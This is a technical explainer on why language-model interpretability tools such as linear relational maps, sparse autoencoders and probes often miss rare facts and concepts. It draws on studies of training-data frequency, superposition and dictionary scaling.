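Hernandez and colleagues fit the map from eight examples. For each example, they put the other seven in the prompt so that the model gives the right kind of answer. They then compute the Jacobian *W*ᵢ, a table of how much each number in *o* changes when each number in *s* changes slightly. *W* is the average of the eight Jacobians, and *b* is the average of *o*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ*s*ᵢ.

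Two scores measure the quality of a map. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map predicts the same token as the full model, whether or not that token is correct. Causality measures whether the map also works in reverse. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, the researchers take the output vector *o*′ for Cat Stevens and calculate the change in *s* that should produce it:

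Δ*s* = *W*⁻¹(*o*′ − *o*)

They add Δ*s* to the vector for Miles Davis and let the model continue. Causality is the share of such edits after which the model gives the intended answer. They invert only the strongest patterns in *W*, because the weak ones would dominate the result if inverted too. Both scores check only the first token of the answer.

In GPT-J, the linear map's faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of 47 relations. Simply adding a constant vector *b* to the subject's representation *s* did worse. The map from a company to its CEO performed poorly, even though the test included only companies whose CEO GPT-J had named correctly. A model can therefore contain a fact that this method does not find.

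### Counting co-occurrences

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared the quality of these maps with counts from the training text for 25 factual relations. They counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, the stretch of text that a model processes at once. OLMo's training data are public and in a known order, so they could count up to any point in training for the models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They examined eight checkpoints, the first after 41 billion tokens. For GPT-J they had to count over whole documents, which gives slightly higher numbers.

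The main measure was causality, because faithfulness can be high when a model gives the same answer to everything, as early checkpoints often do. The average number of times a relation's subjects and objects occurred together correlated with causality at 0.82. The correlation was 0.66 for the number of times the subjects occurred and 0.59 for the objects.

Average causality rose above 0.9 once the average co-occurrence count passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. The threshold was lower in the larger models, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

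The threshold appears to be a number of co-occurrences rather than a share of the text. In OLMo-7B, relations that had passed it after 41 billion tokens already had good maps. The same number still applied after 2 trillion tokens, when 1,000 co-occurrences made up a share about 49 times smaller. If the threshold is a count, more text of the same kind would eventually bring any fact that people mention at a steady rate past it. Stars and their constellations co-occur only about 21 times on average in OLMo-7B's training data, so reaching 1,000 would take roughly 95 trillion tokens.

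These numbers are averages over the pairs in a relation, so they don't mean that every fact needs 1,000 mentions. A relation with ten pairs averages 1,000 mentions per pair if one pair occurs 9,100 times and the other nine occur 100 times each. Good maps are very likely above a threshold and sometimes form below it, although the paper's conclusion reads as if they formed only above it.

A model can also recall facts well when the map for them is poor. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although the map's causality was only 44%. For foods and their countries of origin, causality was higher than accuracy at some earlier checkpoints, at 65% compared with 42%.

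The evidence is also correlational. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would require retraining the models on altered text. Frequent relations differ from rare ones in other respects, such as how well known their subjects are and how many possible answers they have.

### Estimating another model's data

If frequent facts have better maps, the quality of a map should help estimate how often its facts occur in the training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate these counts from faithfulness, causality and related scores. They fitted it on one language model and tested it on another, scaling its estimates by the amount of text each model was trained on. The table gives the percentage of estimates within a factor of ten of the true count. It also gives results for a forest that used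 only the language model's accuracy and its probabilities for the correct answers, and for always guessing the average.

| Count to estimate | Tested on | Map quality | Accuracy and probabilities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | GPT-J | 65 | 42 | 31 |
| Object | OLMo-7B | 49 | 41 | 41 |
| Subject and object together | GPT-J | 76 | 66 | 57 |
| Subject and object together | OLMo-7B | 68 | 60 | 67 |

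Map quality gives a useful estimate of how often an object occurs in GPT-J's training data. For co-occurrences in OLMo's data, it does little better than guessing the average, because most counts are close to the average. All the figures vary by roughly 10 points across held-out relations and runs.

Estimates from a single fact can be far off. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the forest estimated 5,826 occurrences from the fact that she is Prince William's mother and 131 from the same fact about Prince Harry. A low estimate from one fact is therefore weak evidence that the fact's object is rare.

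### Other reasons for a poor map

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) later found a weaker link with frequency across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B. Faithfulness had a correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence and 0.57 with the frequency of the objects. This is not a direct replication, because they measured faithfulness instead of causality and correlated ranks instead of values.

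They found a better predictor that uses no information about the relation. It starts from the neutral prompt "Miles Davis is known for" and uses averaged Jacobians to estimate which words the model is likely to produce about him. For each relation, they recorded how high the model's own answers ranked among these words. This ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness, and of 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models. A map therefore tends to work when the answer is among the things the subject is known for. An answer could plausibly become this prominent by appearing often with the subject in the training data.

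Rarity also seems to matter within a relation. Rohweder and colleagues tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The model named all 22 capitals correctly, but the map produced only 12. It produced the right capital for seven of the nine countries in the original dataset, but for only five of the 13 that the researchers had added, which are rarer in text. For Ivory Coast and Morocco, it produced Paris. The sample is small, but similar errors occur with other rare items, whose vectors take on the properties of more common ones.

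Ambiguous names can cause the same error. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the most prominent words included "machining" and "manufacturing", because "CNC" usually refers to computer-controlled machine tools. The poor maps for constellations may therefore result partly from confusing names as well as low counts.

The fitting method also misses some linear maps that exist. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) used more examples per relation and a different target, the output vector of the answer token. Hernandez and colleagues' method, fitted on a few examples, had found no linear encoding of that target. With more examples, a linear map ranked the correct answer first in 53% to 55% of cases in three models, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

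### Omitting a feature or sharing a direction

Co-occurrence counts do not explain why a model would leave something out, but its limited number of dimensions might. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a text is about music, and in a linear representation each feature has its own direction. A space of *m* dimensions has only *m* mutually perpendicular directions, probably far fewer than the number of features that would help a language model.

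Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this problem in a small network. Its input *x* has one number per feature, and most of the numbers are zero in any one example. The network compresses them to *m* numbers and tries to rebuild the input:

*h* = *Wx*
*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is one feature's vector. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, the network keeps only the *m* most important features, as a low-rank approximation does.

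With ReLU, the result depends on how often the features are active, meaning above zero. Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When all five were always active, the two most important got a dimension each and the others got no vector. When each was active 20% of the time, four of them formed two pairs of opposite vectors, and the fifth still had no vector. At 10%, all five had vectors, arranged in a pentagon. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition.

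The smallest case, with two features and one dimension, is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose that each feature is independently active with probability *p*, and that its value is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The network can give the first feature the whole dimension and omit the second. Its best guess for the second is then always the average, *p*/2, and the expected squared error is

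*p*/3 − *p*²/4

Alternatively, the two features can share the dimension, with vectors 1 and −1. If only one is active, ReLU removes the unwanted negative output and the network rebuilds the input exactly. If both are active, they partly cancel, and each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. This happens with probability *p*², and the expected squared error over both features is

*p*²/3

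| Probability of being active | Error from omitting | Error from sharing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 | 9.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.000333 | 0.00000033 | 999 |

Omission adds a loss roughly proportional to *p*, while sharing adds a loss proportional to *p*². Making both features a hundred times rarer reduces the loss from omission about a hundredfold and the loss from sharing ten-thousandfold, so rare activity favors sharing. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) use the same comparison in *Emergent phases of superposition* to show that when features are independent and rarely active, a network can always do better by storing more features than it has dimensions.

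Importance works in the other direction. Suppose that an error on the second feature counts only *I* times as much as an error on the first. Sharing still damages the first feature at full cost, so omitting the second is better when

*I* < 2*p* / (4 − 5*p*)

At *p* = 0.1, the network should omit the second feature if it is less than about 1/17 as important as the first. At *p* = 0.001, the threshold falls to about 1/2,000.

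### Rarer than the other features

The comparison so far assumes both features are equally rare. If the second feature is active with a small probability *p* but has to share with one that is active with probability *q*, the two collide with probability *pq*. The benefit of representing the rare feature and the loss from collisions are then both proportional to *p*. If the features are equally important, omitting the rare one adds about 1/*q* times as much loss as sharing. This ratio doesn't depend on *p*, so sharing adds much less loss than omission only if the other feature is also rare.

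A rare feature has a further disadvantage when many features share a limited number of dimensions. Opposite pairs can hold only two features per dimension. If a network stores more than that, some vectors overlap in the positive direction, so an active feature slightly switches on the outputs of others. A negative bias can filter out small false signals, but it also weakens the true ones. False signals for a rare feature occur whenever its neighbors are active, so the error they cause does not shrink with *p*, while the benefit of representing the feature does.

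Guo and colleagues trained such networks on 10,000 features, of which 50 were active in an average input. In narrow networks, some features had vectors of substantial length and the rest had vectors close to zero, even though all were equally frequent and equally important. As the width increased, more features got vectors, until none were missing. The width needed for this grows in proportion to

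*E* × ln(*n*/*E*)

where *n* is the number of features and *E* is the average number active at once. For these networks the expression equals about 265, which gives only the order of magnitude because the formula leaves out a constant factor.

When the researchers made some features more frequent than others, narrow networks were more likely to represent the frequent ones, and representing all the features required a wider network. The omitted features are merged, in the sense used for the six-item table, because their vectors are all close to zero. Features that share a dimension stay distinct if they are rarely active together.

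A feature lowers the average loss per token by roughly its frequency times the improvement it brings each time it is active. A feature that is active once in a million tokens and lowers the loss by 5 each time contributes 0.000005 per token. One that is active once in a thousand tokens and lowers the loss by only 0.01 contributes twice as much. A model with room for only one of them would do better to represent the more common feature, even though it helps less each time.

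This limit differs from the one Merullo and colleagues measured. The toy networks can draw unlimited examples, so whether they omit a feature depends on its share of the data. More data of the same kind would not prevent the omission, though a wider network might. An inert category could therefore pass a threshold of 1,000 examples in a large enough text and still contribute too little to get a vector.

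It is uncertain how closely language models follow the toy networks. Features in the toy data are mostly independent, and the toy networks use them only to rebuild the input, whereas a language model uses features to compute other features. Guo and colleagues say their results still need to be verified for other architectures and losses.

### Rare facts in recent models

Rare facts, like rare tokens, get few training updates. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a model can also often lower its loss on a rare fact more by predicting a common, generic continuation than by learning the correct name.

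Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, marked every mention of every entity in the English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team", so that they could measure the effect of frequency with exact counts. They then trained models of 170 million to 1 billion parameters on the text. The number of passages that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer predicted the models' accuracy better than the popularity of either one's Wikipedia page.

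Frequency only partly explained which facts a model learned. Gottesman and colleagues found that between two checkpoints, the largest model learned some facts that appeared only one to ten times in that interval and forgot some that appeared more than 1,000 times. Among the more frequent facts, those it answered correctly were more likely to appear in passages that gave both names explicitly. Nearly all passages for the rarest facts gave both names, so explicit naming could not explain which of those facts the model learned.

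Much larger models contain most of the rare facts that researchers have tested, but often fail to produce them when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the answer and having it complete the sentence or answer a question. They checked whether it could recall the fact without the passage by asking four questions, two in each direction. One pair might ask which band first performed at a certain club, and the other where that band first performed. A fact counted as recalled only if the model usually answered all four correctly.

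GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25% to 33% when they answered without first reasoning step by step. Popular facts were only a few percentage points more likely than obscure ones to be stored, but often more than 25 points more likely to be recalled. Across models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that a model could not recall directly.

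A wrong answer to a direct question is therefore poor evidence that a fact is missing from a large model. Many such facts are present but undetected, like the missing linear maps. But the result does not mean that a handful of mentions is enough, because Calderon and colleagues measured popularity by visits to Wikipedia pages, not by counts in the training data. Even an obscure fact from Wikipedia may occur many times in that data, since developers tend to favor Wikipedia as a source and other sites copy it.

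### Can a fact need fewer mentions?

Larger models seem to need fewer mentions of a fact, but the evidence is mixed. OLMo-7B needed about a quarter as many co-occurrences as OLMo-1B for a good linear map. In Gottesman and colleagues' models, going from 170 million to 1 billion parameters improved accuracy on pairs that occurred together in at least 100 passages but had little effect on rarer pairs. Calderon and colleagues found that larger models store more facts, but that size alone does not necessarily improve recall. Larger models usually also train on more text, and OpenAI and Google do not publish the training data for GPT-5 and Gemini 3. These models' high scores could reflect more mentions of each fact in the data as well as a need for fewer mentions.

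Retrieval looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, so the model can use a fact it has not learned in training. It does not reduce how often a fact must occur for the model to learn it. An experiment by Gottesman and colleagues gives indirect evidence that retrieval works well for rare facts. They put a false statement in the prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and checked whether the model repeated it. The model did so most often when the subject and the true answer had seldom occurred together in training. A document in the prompt should therefore easily influence the model's answer when the fact is rare, but so should a document that contains an error.

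Synthetic restatement uses a language model to write a fact in many ways and adds the results to the training text. This increases the number of mentions, and each new wording may help more than an exact copy. Calderon and colleagues found that recall fails most often when a question differs from the original text, for example by reversing the order of subject and object. This suggests that restating a rare fact in both directions should help more than repeating one sentence. A direct test would train one model on exact copies and another on new wordings, then compare how many mentions each needs to learn the fact.

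The timing of the extra mentions may matter too. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning, a shorter stage after the main training. Once a model has learned these facts, it becomes more likely to invent false answers to other questions.

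## Why sparse autoencoders lack features for rare concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that searches a language model's activations for concepts without being given a list. Linear maps and direct questions, by contrast, require a researcher who already knows which fact to look for, and they still miss some of the facts the model contains. SAEs often miss rare concepts, even ones the model has learned well.

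### What an SAE minimizes

The method assumes that a model represents concepts as directions in its activations, in superposition. An SAE learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the activations have dimensions, and rebuilds each activation vector *x* from a few of them:

*x̂* = *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is the direction of dictionary entry *i*, *b* is a constant vector, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the entry's activity. To compute the activity, the SAE takes the dot product of *x* with a learned vector, adds a constant, and applies ReLU. Researchers also call the entries features, and work out what each one represents by reading the texts that activate it.

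Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs to minimize the average over tokens of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which keeps most entries inactive on any one token. It includes the length of *d*ᵢ because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions.

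A simple case shows why this objective favors common concepts. Suppose that a concept occurs in a fraction *p* of tokens and each time adds a vector of length *a* to the activations, at right angles to everything else. Without an entry for the concept, the squared error is *a*² each time. With an entry of length 1 and activity *f*, the loss is (*a* − *f*)² + *λf*, which is lowest when *f* = *a* − *λ*/2. If *a* is larger than *λ*/2, the entry therefore lowers the average loss by

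*p* × (*a* − *λ*/2)²

If all concepts have the same *a*, the best dictionary of *N* entries covers the *N* most frequent concepts. A larger *a* can compensate for some rarity, but tripling *a* − *λ*/2 makes up for only a ninefold difference in frequency.

Like a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a language model with limited dimensions does best to favor common features. But the model's loss depends on how well it predicts text, while the SAE's depends only on how well it reconstructs the model's activations. A concept can therefore be useful enough for the model to represent but too rare to get a feature in the SAE's dictionary, in which case the SAE would not detect it.

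### The completeness test

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The researchers called an entry dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The table gives the number of live entries, calculated from the share of dead ones.

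| Dictionary | Entries | Dead | Live entries | One over the live entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million | 1 in 1.03 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

To test whether a dictionary had an entry for a concept, the researchers gave Claude a prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recorded the five most active entries on the last token. Claude then explained what each entry responds to, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically named the concept, or part of it, as the most important element. An entry described as responding to mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman, would just pass, but one described as responding to mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman would fail.

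Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. The test may miss some features, since a borough's feature could rank below the top five or have a poor explanation, but the matched features clearly don't cover everything the model can recall about London.

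They then measured how a concept's chance of having an entry depends on its frequency in the training text, using 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names and a wide range of frequencies. Elements that the text often mentions almost always had entries, while those it mentions rarely or not at all lacked them. Helium should therefore be more likely to have an entry than an obscure reactive metal.

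The larger dictionaries had entries for rarer concepts. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having an entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries, and this threshold was similar in all four categories. When Templeton and colleagues multiplied the frequencies by the number of live entries, the results for the three dictionaries fell on roughly the same S-shaped curve.

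Zipf's law may explain the frequency threshold below which concepts lack features, though this explanation is speculative. If concept frequencies follow this law and a dictionary covers the *N* most common concepts, the rarest of these has a frequency of *p*₁/*N*, where *p*₁ is the frequency of the most common concept. Since *p*₁ is below 1, the threshold would be somewhat below 1/*N*.

The exact threshold is uncertain because the researchers counted each name by searching for it with a space on either side. This method counts the verb "lead" as the metal and would miss a name followed by a comma. The trend across the three dictionaries is more reliable because such errors affect them all alike.

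### A concept seen once in a billion tokens

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live entries, some 83 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If 65% of the entries were still dead, it would need nearly 3 billion in total.

A larger SAE would also need more data. Templeton and colleagues point out that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, its training data must grow in proportion to its number of entries. If it needed 1,000 examples, learning a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a trillion tokens. Training compute is proportional to the number of entries times the number of tokens, so 83 times as many of each would require roughly 7,000 times as much compute.

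Even the count of live entries is unreliable for concepts this rare. A concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of being absent from a sample of 10 million, and an entry that responds only to that concept would then be counted as dead. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, the chance is 99%. Some of the 34M dictionary's dead entries could therefore respond to rare concepts, though the test cannot show how many.

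A concept without its own entry in the dictionary may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which the broader entries "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify. Combinations of entries for London, local government and parts of the city may likewise represent the missing boroughs, but someone searching the dictionary for an entry about one of those boroughs would still not find one.

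The test also doesn't show whether a feature is missing because the concept was rare in the SAE's training data or because it was rare in the model's. The SAEs learned from a mixture of text very similar to Claude's, so concepts that were rare in one were also rare in the other. The London example suggests that the SAE missed directions that the model has, but the model could know a borough's name without having a separate direction for it.

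### When common features take many entries

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of dividing *N* entries among features. If feature *i* is active with probability *p*ᵢ and gets *n*ᵢ entries, training minimizes

Σᵢ *p*ᵢ *L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ), with Σᵢ *n*ᵢ = *N*

where *L*ᵢ is the loss on that feature. The model assumes that each entry serves a single feature and that different features occupy perpendicular directions. If every feature is simply on or off, one entry is enough for each, and the *N* entries go to the *N* most frequent features.

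Some features vary in more than one dimension. Word embeddings, for example, arrange the months in a circle, which one direction cannot represent. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as they added dictionary entries, up to several dozen, because each entry could cover a shorter arc. Once a dictionary has a few entries for the circle, another circle entry may still lower the loss more than a first entry for a rare concept would.

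To see how far this could go, they assumed that *p*ᵢ is proportional to *i*^−(1+*α*) and that the loss on each feature falls as *n*^−*β*. Entries are divided optimally when one more entry would save the same amount on every feature, so *n*ᵢ is proportional to *p*ᵢ^(1/(1+*β*)). If *β* is larger than *α*, the number of features with at least one entry grows in proportion to *N*. If *β* is smaller, it grows only as

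*N*^((1+*β*)/(1+*α*))

With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.2, a dictionary 100 times as large would cover only about 40 times as many features. A single many-dimensional feature can cause this shortfall. In a simulation where the most common feature was many-dimensional and all others were either on or off, a dictionary of 100 million entries found only 3 million features, because the other 97 million entries all went to the most common feature.

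Nobody knows whether real SAEs behave this way, because *α* and *β* are unknown for language models. Some artificial shapes took up thousands of entries. But extra entries soon stopped helping when Michaud and colleagues varied the points' distance from the origin as well as their direction, which may be more realistic. Zipf's law corresponds to *α* = 0, which would rule the problem out, but the frequencies of names in text need not match those of all the features in a model.

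Templeton and colleagues' larger dictionaries seem both to divide concepts more finely and to cover new ones. The 1M dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the 4M dictionary had two, and the 34M dictionary had eleven more specific ones. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of features about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest.

### A guarantee for the most common features

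Researchers have often taken such splitting as a sign that SAE features are unstable. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved that under certain conditions, larger and larger dictionaries recover more and more of the same underlying features, most common first. They assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of features, each with its own direction, and that only a few are active at once. With the features numbered from most to least common, a dictionary of *m* entries recovers feature *i* if

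*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* × (*p*ₘ₊₁ + *p*ₘ₊₂ + …)

where *C* is a constant. In other words, the feature must be common compared with all the features beyond the *m*th taken together. The theorem also requires a nearly optimal dictionary with the right number of active entries per input, and any two features must sometimes occur apart. If two features always occur together, no dictionary can separate them.

The guarantee covers far fewer features than the dictionary has entries. If *p*ᵢ is proportional to 1/*i*² and *C* is 1, the features beyond the *m*th have a combined frequency proportional to about 1/*m*, so the theorem guarantees recovery of only the √*m* most common features, or 1,000 for a dictionary with a million entries. Under Zipf's law, it covers almost no features. Peng and colleagues' simulations recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees, and they expect a stronger version is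 possible.

Tests of the theory used SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions, trained on embeddings of whole texts from two models. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-direction dictionaries had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary, and common features were more likely to have one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. The median overlap was 1% for principal components, which are directions chosen to capture the most variance.

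An entry can also be missing for reasons other than rarity. In one set of dictionaries, the version with 512 entries had an entry for the prefix "a" that responded to 96% of the examples beginning with "ab". With 2,048 entries, "ab" had its own entry, and the entry for "a" responded to only 24% of those examples. Recovery of the general prefix improved again in the largest dictionaries. The dip also disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active entries per text as the largest, so it was probably caused by an overly strict sparsity limit.

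The theorem implies that changing the training text should change which concepts a dictionary recovers, because the order in which it recovers them depends on how common they are in that text. The theorem does not give the dictionary size needed to include a particular rare concept. It also does not cover features that need more than one direction, which cause the problem in Michaud and colleagues' model.

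### Larger dictionaries and targeted text

Making a dictionary larger adds rare concepts but can make its entries less reliable. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs for image models, using photographs in which people had labeled attributes such as a bird's striped belly. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but their matched entries tended to respond less reliably when the researchers changed a single attribute in an image. Medium-sized dictionaries gave the best balance. A larger dictionary is also more likely to match a label by accident, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. This precaution would also make sense in any search for a rare concept with few examples.

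Training on targeted text makes a concept more frequent in the training data without enlarging the dictionary. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with a general dictionary of 16,384 entries for Gemma 2B. They used about 9,200 tokens of physics text to find similar passages in a general web collection, then continued training the dictionary on 13.9 million tokens of those passages. For comparison, they also continued training the original dictionary on the whole collection.

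To measure coverage, they listed the ten tokens that each entry most strongly makes the model predict. The lists from the physics dictionary contained a much larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers, many of them physics terms. The language model was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the SAE's training text. A concept can therefore be missing from an SAE because it is rare in the SAE's training text, even when the model represents it, which helps with the question that Templeton and colleagues' test left open.

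*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Kissane and colleagues that SAEs trained on general text had no features for a chat model's refusals, while SAEs trained on chats did. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers, using about 50 million tokens, and compared them with Gemma Scope, Google's general-purpose SAEs for the same models. The medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance and had features for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. The Gemma Scope features active on medical text included ones for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an".

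If a linear formula can predict an SAE's error from the activations, the error probably contains directions that the dictionary could have learned. The medical dictionaries' errors were less predictable in this way than Gemma Scope's, which suggests that the medical dictionaries missed fewer such directions.

Some of the advantage may come from the uniform format of the medical questions. In Muhamed and colleagues' experiments, repeated training on the small physics sample improved results on similar text but made them worse on physics text in another format. Targeted training also requires knowing which subject to target, so it can't reveal a rare concept that nobody suspects.

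Muhamed and colleagues tried changing the loss as well, so that rare concepts within the chosen subject would count for more. Instead of averaging the losses *L*ⱼ of the *n* examples in a batch, they minimize

(1/*t*) × log[(1/*n*) Σⱼ exp(*tL*ⱼ)]

Suppose 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one example, which contains a rare concept, has a loss of 5. An ordinary average gives each example 1% of the weight, but with *t* = 2 the rare example gets 97%. This loss improved the detection of concepts but gave less precise control over individual ones. It would also give extra weight to garbled text, which is hard to reconstruct too.

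One practical test used targeted dictionaries to remove gender information from a classifier that had been trained to tell professors from nurses on examples of only male professors and female nurses. Accuracy on the worst-classified group rose by 12.5%. But gender is a common concept, so this result is weak evidence about rare ones.

### Learning rare entries faster

A sparse autoencoder can fail to learn a rare concept even when its dictionary has room for it, because a dictionary entry gets a useful training signal only when its concept occurs. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an isolated feature that is active with probability *ρ*. Under ordinary gradient descent with learning rate *η*, the remaining error in the feature's direction after time *t* is proportional to exp(−*ηρt*), so a feature that is 800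 times rarer takes 800 times as long to learn. The Adam optimizer reduces this ratio, but in a simplified case the rarer feature still takes at least √800, or about 28, times as long.

BeFOND divides each update by a matrix that measures how strongly the parameters affect the model's probabilities. For an isolated feature, this cancels *ρ*, so the error falls as exp(−*ηt*) however rare the feature is. The proof assumes that the estimated activities stay fixed during the update and that the feature co-occurrences expected under the model match those estimates. BeFOND also estimates the activities in repeated steps instead of one. If one feature already explains part of the input, the estimates for overlapping features go down.

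Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on artificial data with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, and gave each dictionary the same number of entries as there were features. The table shows several methods' F1 scores for detecting the rarest quarter of the features. F1 combines the share of a feature's occurrences that an entry detects with the share of that entry's detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. For three methods, the researchers also tried modified training, mostly to prevent dead entries.

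| Method | F1, rarest quarter | Dead entries | F1 with modified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.19 | 8,092 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK | 0.30 | 1,672 | 0.59 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.41 | 5,159 | 0.85 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.82 | 2 | not tested |
| BeFOND | 0.95 | 0 or 1 | not tested |

The modified training closed much of the gap, so many of the original failures came from dictionary entries that died during training rather than from a fixed limit of the method. The dictionary had room for every feature, so the test measures how well the methods learn, not which features they leave out when space is short. BeFOND also averages its loss over the data, so a dictionary that is too small should still favor common features.

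BeFOND was trained with 524,288 entries on activations from Gemma 2 2B. Across 113 classification tasks, its best single entry for each concept classified texts correctly 78.9% of the time on average, compared with 77.4% for the best standard method trained on the same amount of data. It matched Gemma Scope's score after about 6 million training tokens, while Gemma Scope had used 8 billion. Training took 12 to 14 times as long as with BatchTopK. The tasks do not single out rare concepts.

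Even the rarest features in the artificial data occurred about once in 2,000 examples, 500,000 times as often as a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The 50 million tokens that Vafaii and colleagues used for Gemma would have about a 5% chance of containing such a concept. Faster updates cannot help an SAE learn a concept that is absent from its training text.

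## What a probe can show about a rare concept

Researchers who know which concept they are looking for can test for it even if an SAE has no entry for it. They can collect texts with and without the concept and train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the concept is present. But training a probe requires labeled examples, and a rare concept has few. With too few examples, a probe can seem to work when it has learned nothing about the concept, or fail even though the model represents the concept well.

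### Training and testing a probe

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation vector *x*, plus a constant *b*. It adds up the weighted numbers and converts the sum to a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*v* · *x* + *b*)))

The weights *v* define a direction in activation space, so the probe tests for a linear representation of the concept. Training adjusts *v* and *b* to raise the probabilities that the probe assigns to the correct labels.

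Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes for 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a newspaper headline ran on the front page. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and kept one layer's activations at the last token. They trained each probe on up to 1,024 texts, used validation to choose settings such as regularization strength, and tested the probe on at least 100 texts not used for training or validation. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing.

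### Perfect fits and held-out tests

Suppose there are 200 labeled examples and the activations have 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe fits every label if its weights *v* satisfy *v* · *x*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ for each example *i*, where *x*ᵢ is the activation vector and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the example contains the concept and −1 if it doesn't. This gives 200 equations with 4,096 unknowns. Unless one of the activation vectors is a linear combination of the others, a solution exists for each of the 2²⁰⁰ possible labelings, including one chosen by coin flips. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore not evidence that the activations represent the concept. The problem remains even with much more data, since a theorem proved by Thomas Cover in 1965 implies that half of all labelings are still separable with 8,194 examples.

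In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes to detect 148 concepts, such as dogs and buildings, in an image network, using 50 images with each concept and 50 without. Every probe fit its training images perfectly, but average accuracy on new images was 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A perfect fit also leaves the probe's direction partly undetermined. Without regularization, different optimizers produce different directions, so two probes with the same training score can locate the concept differently.

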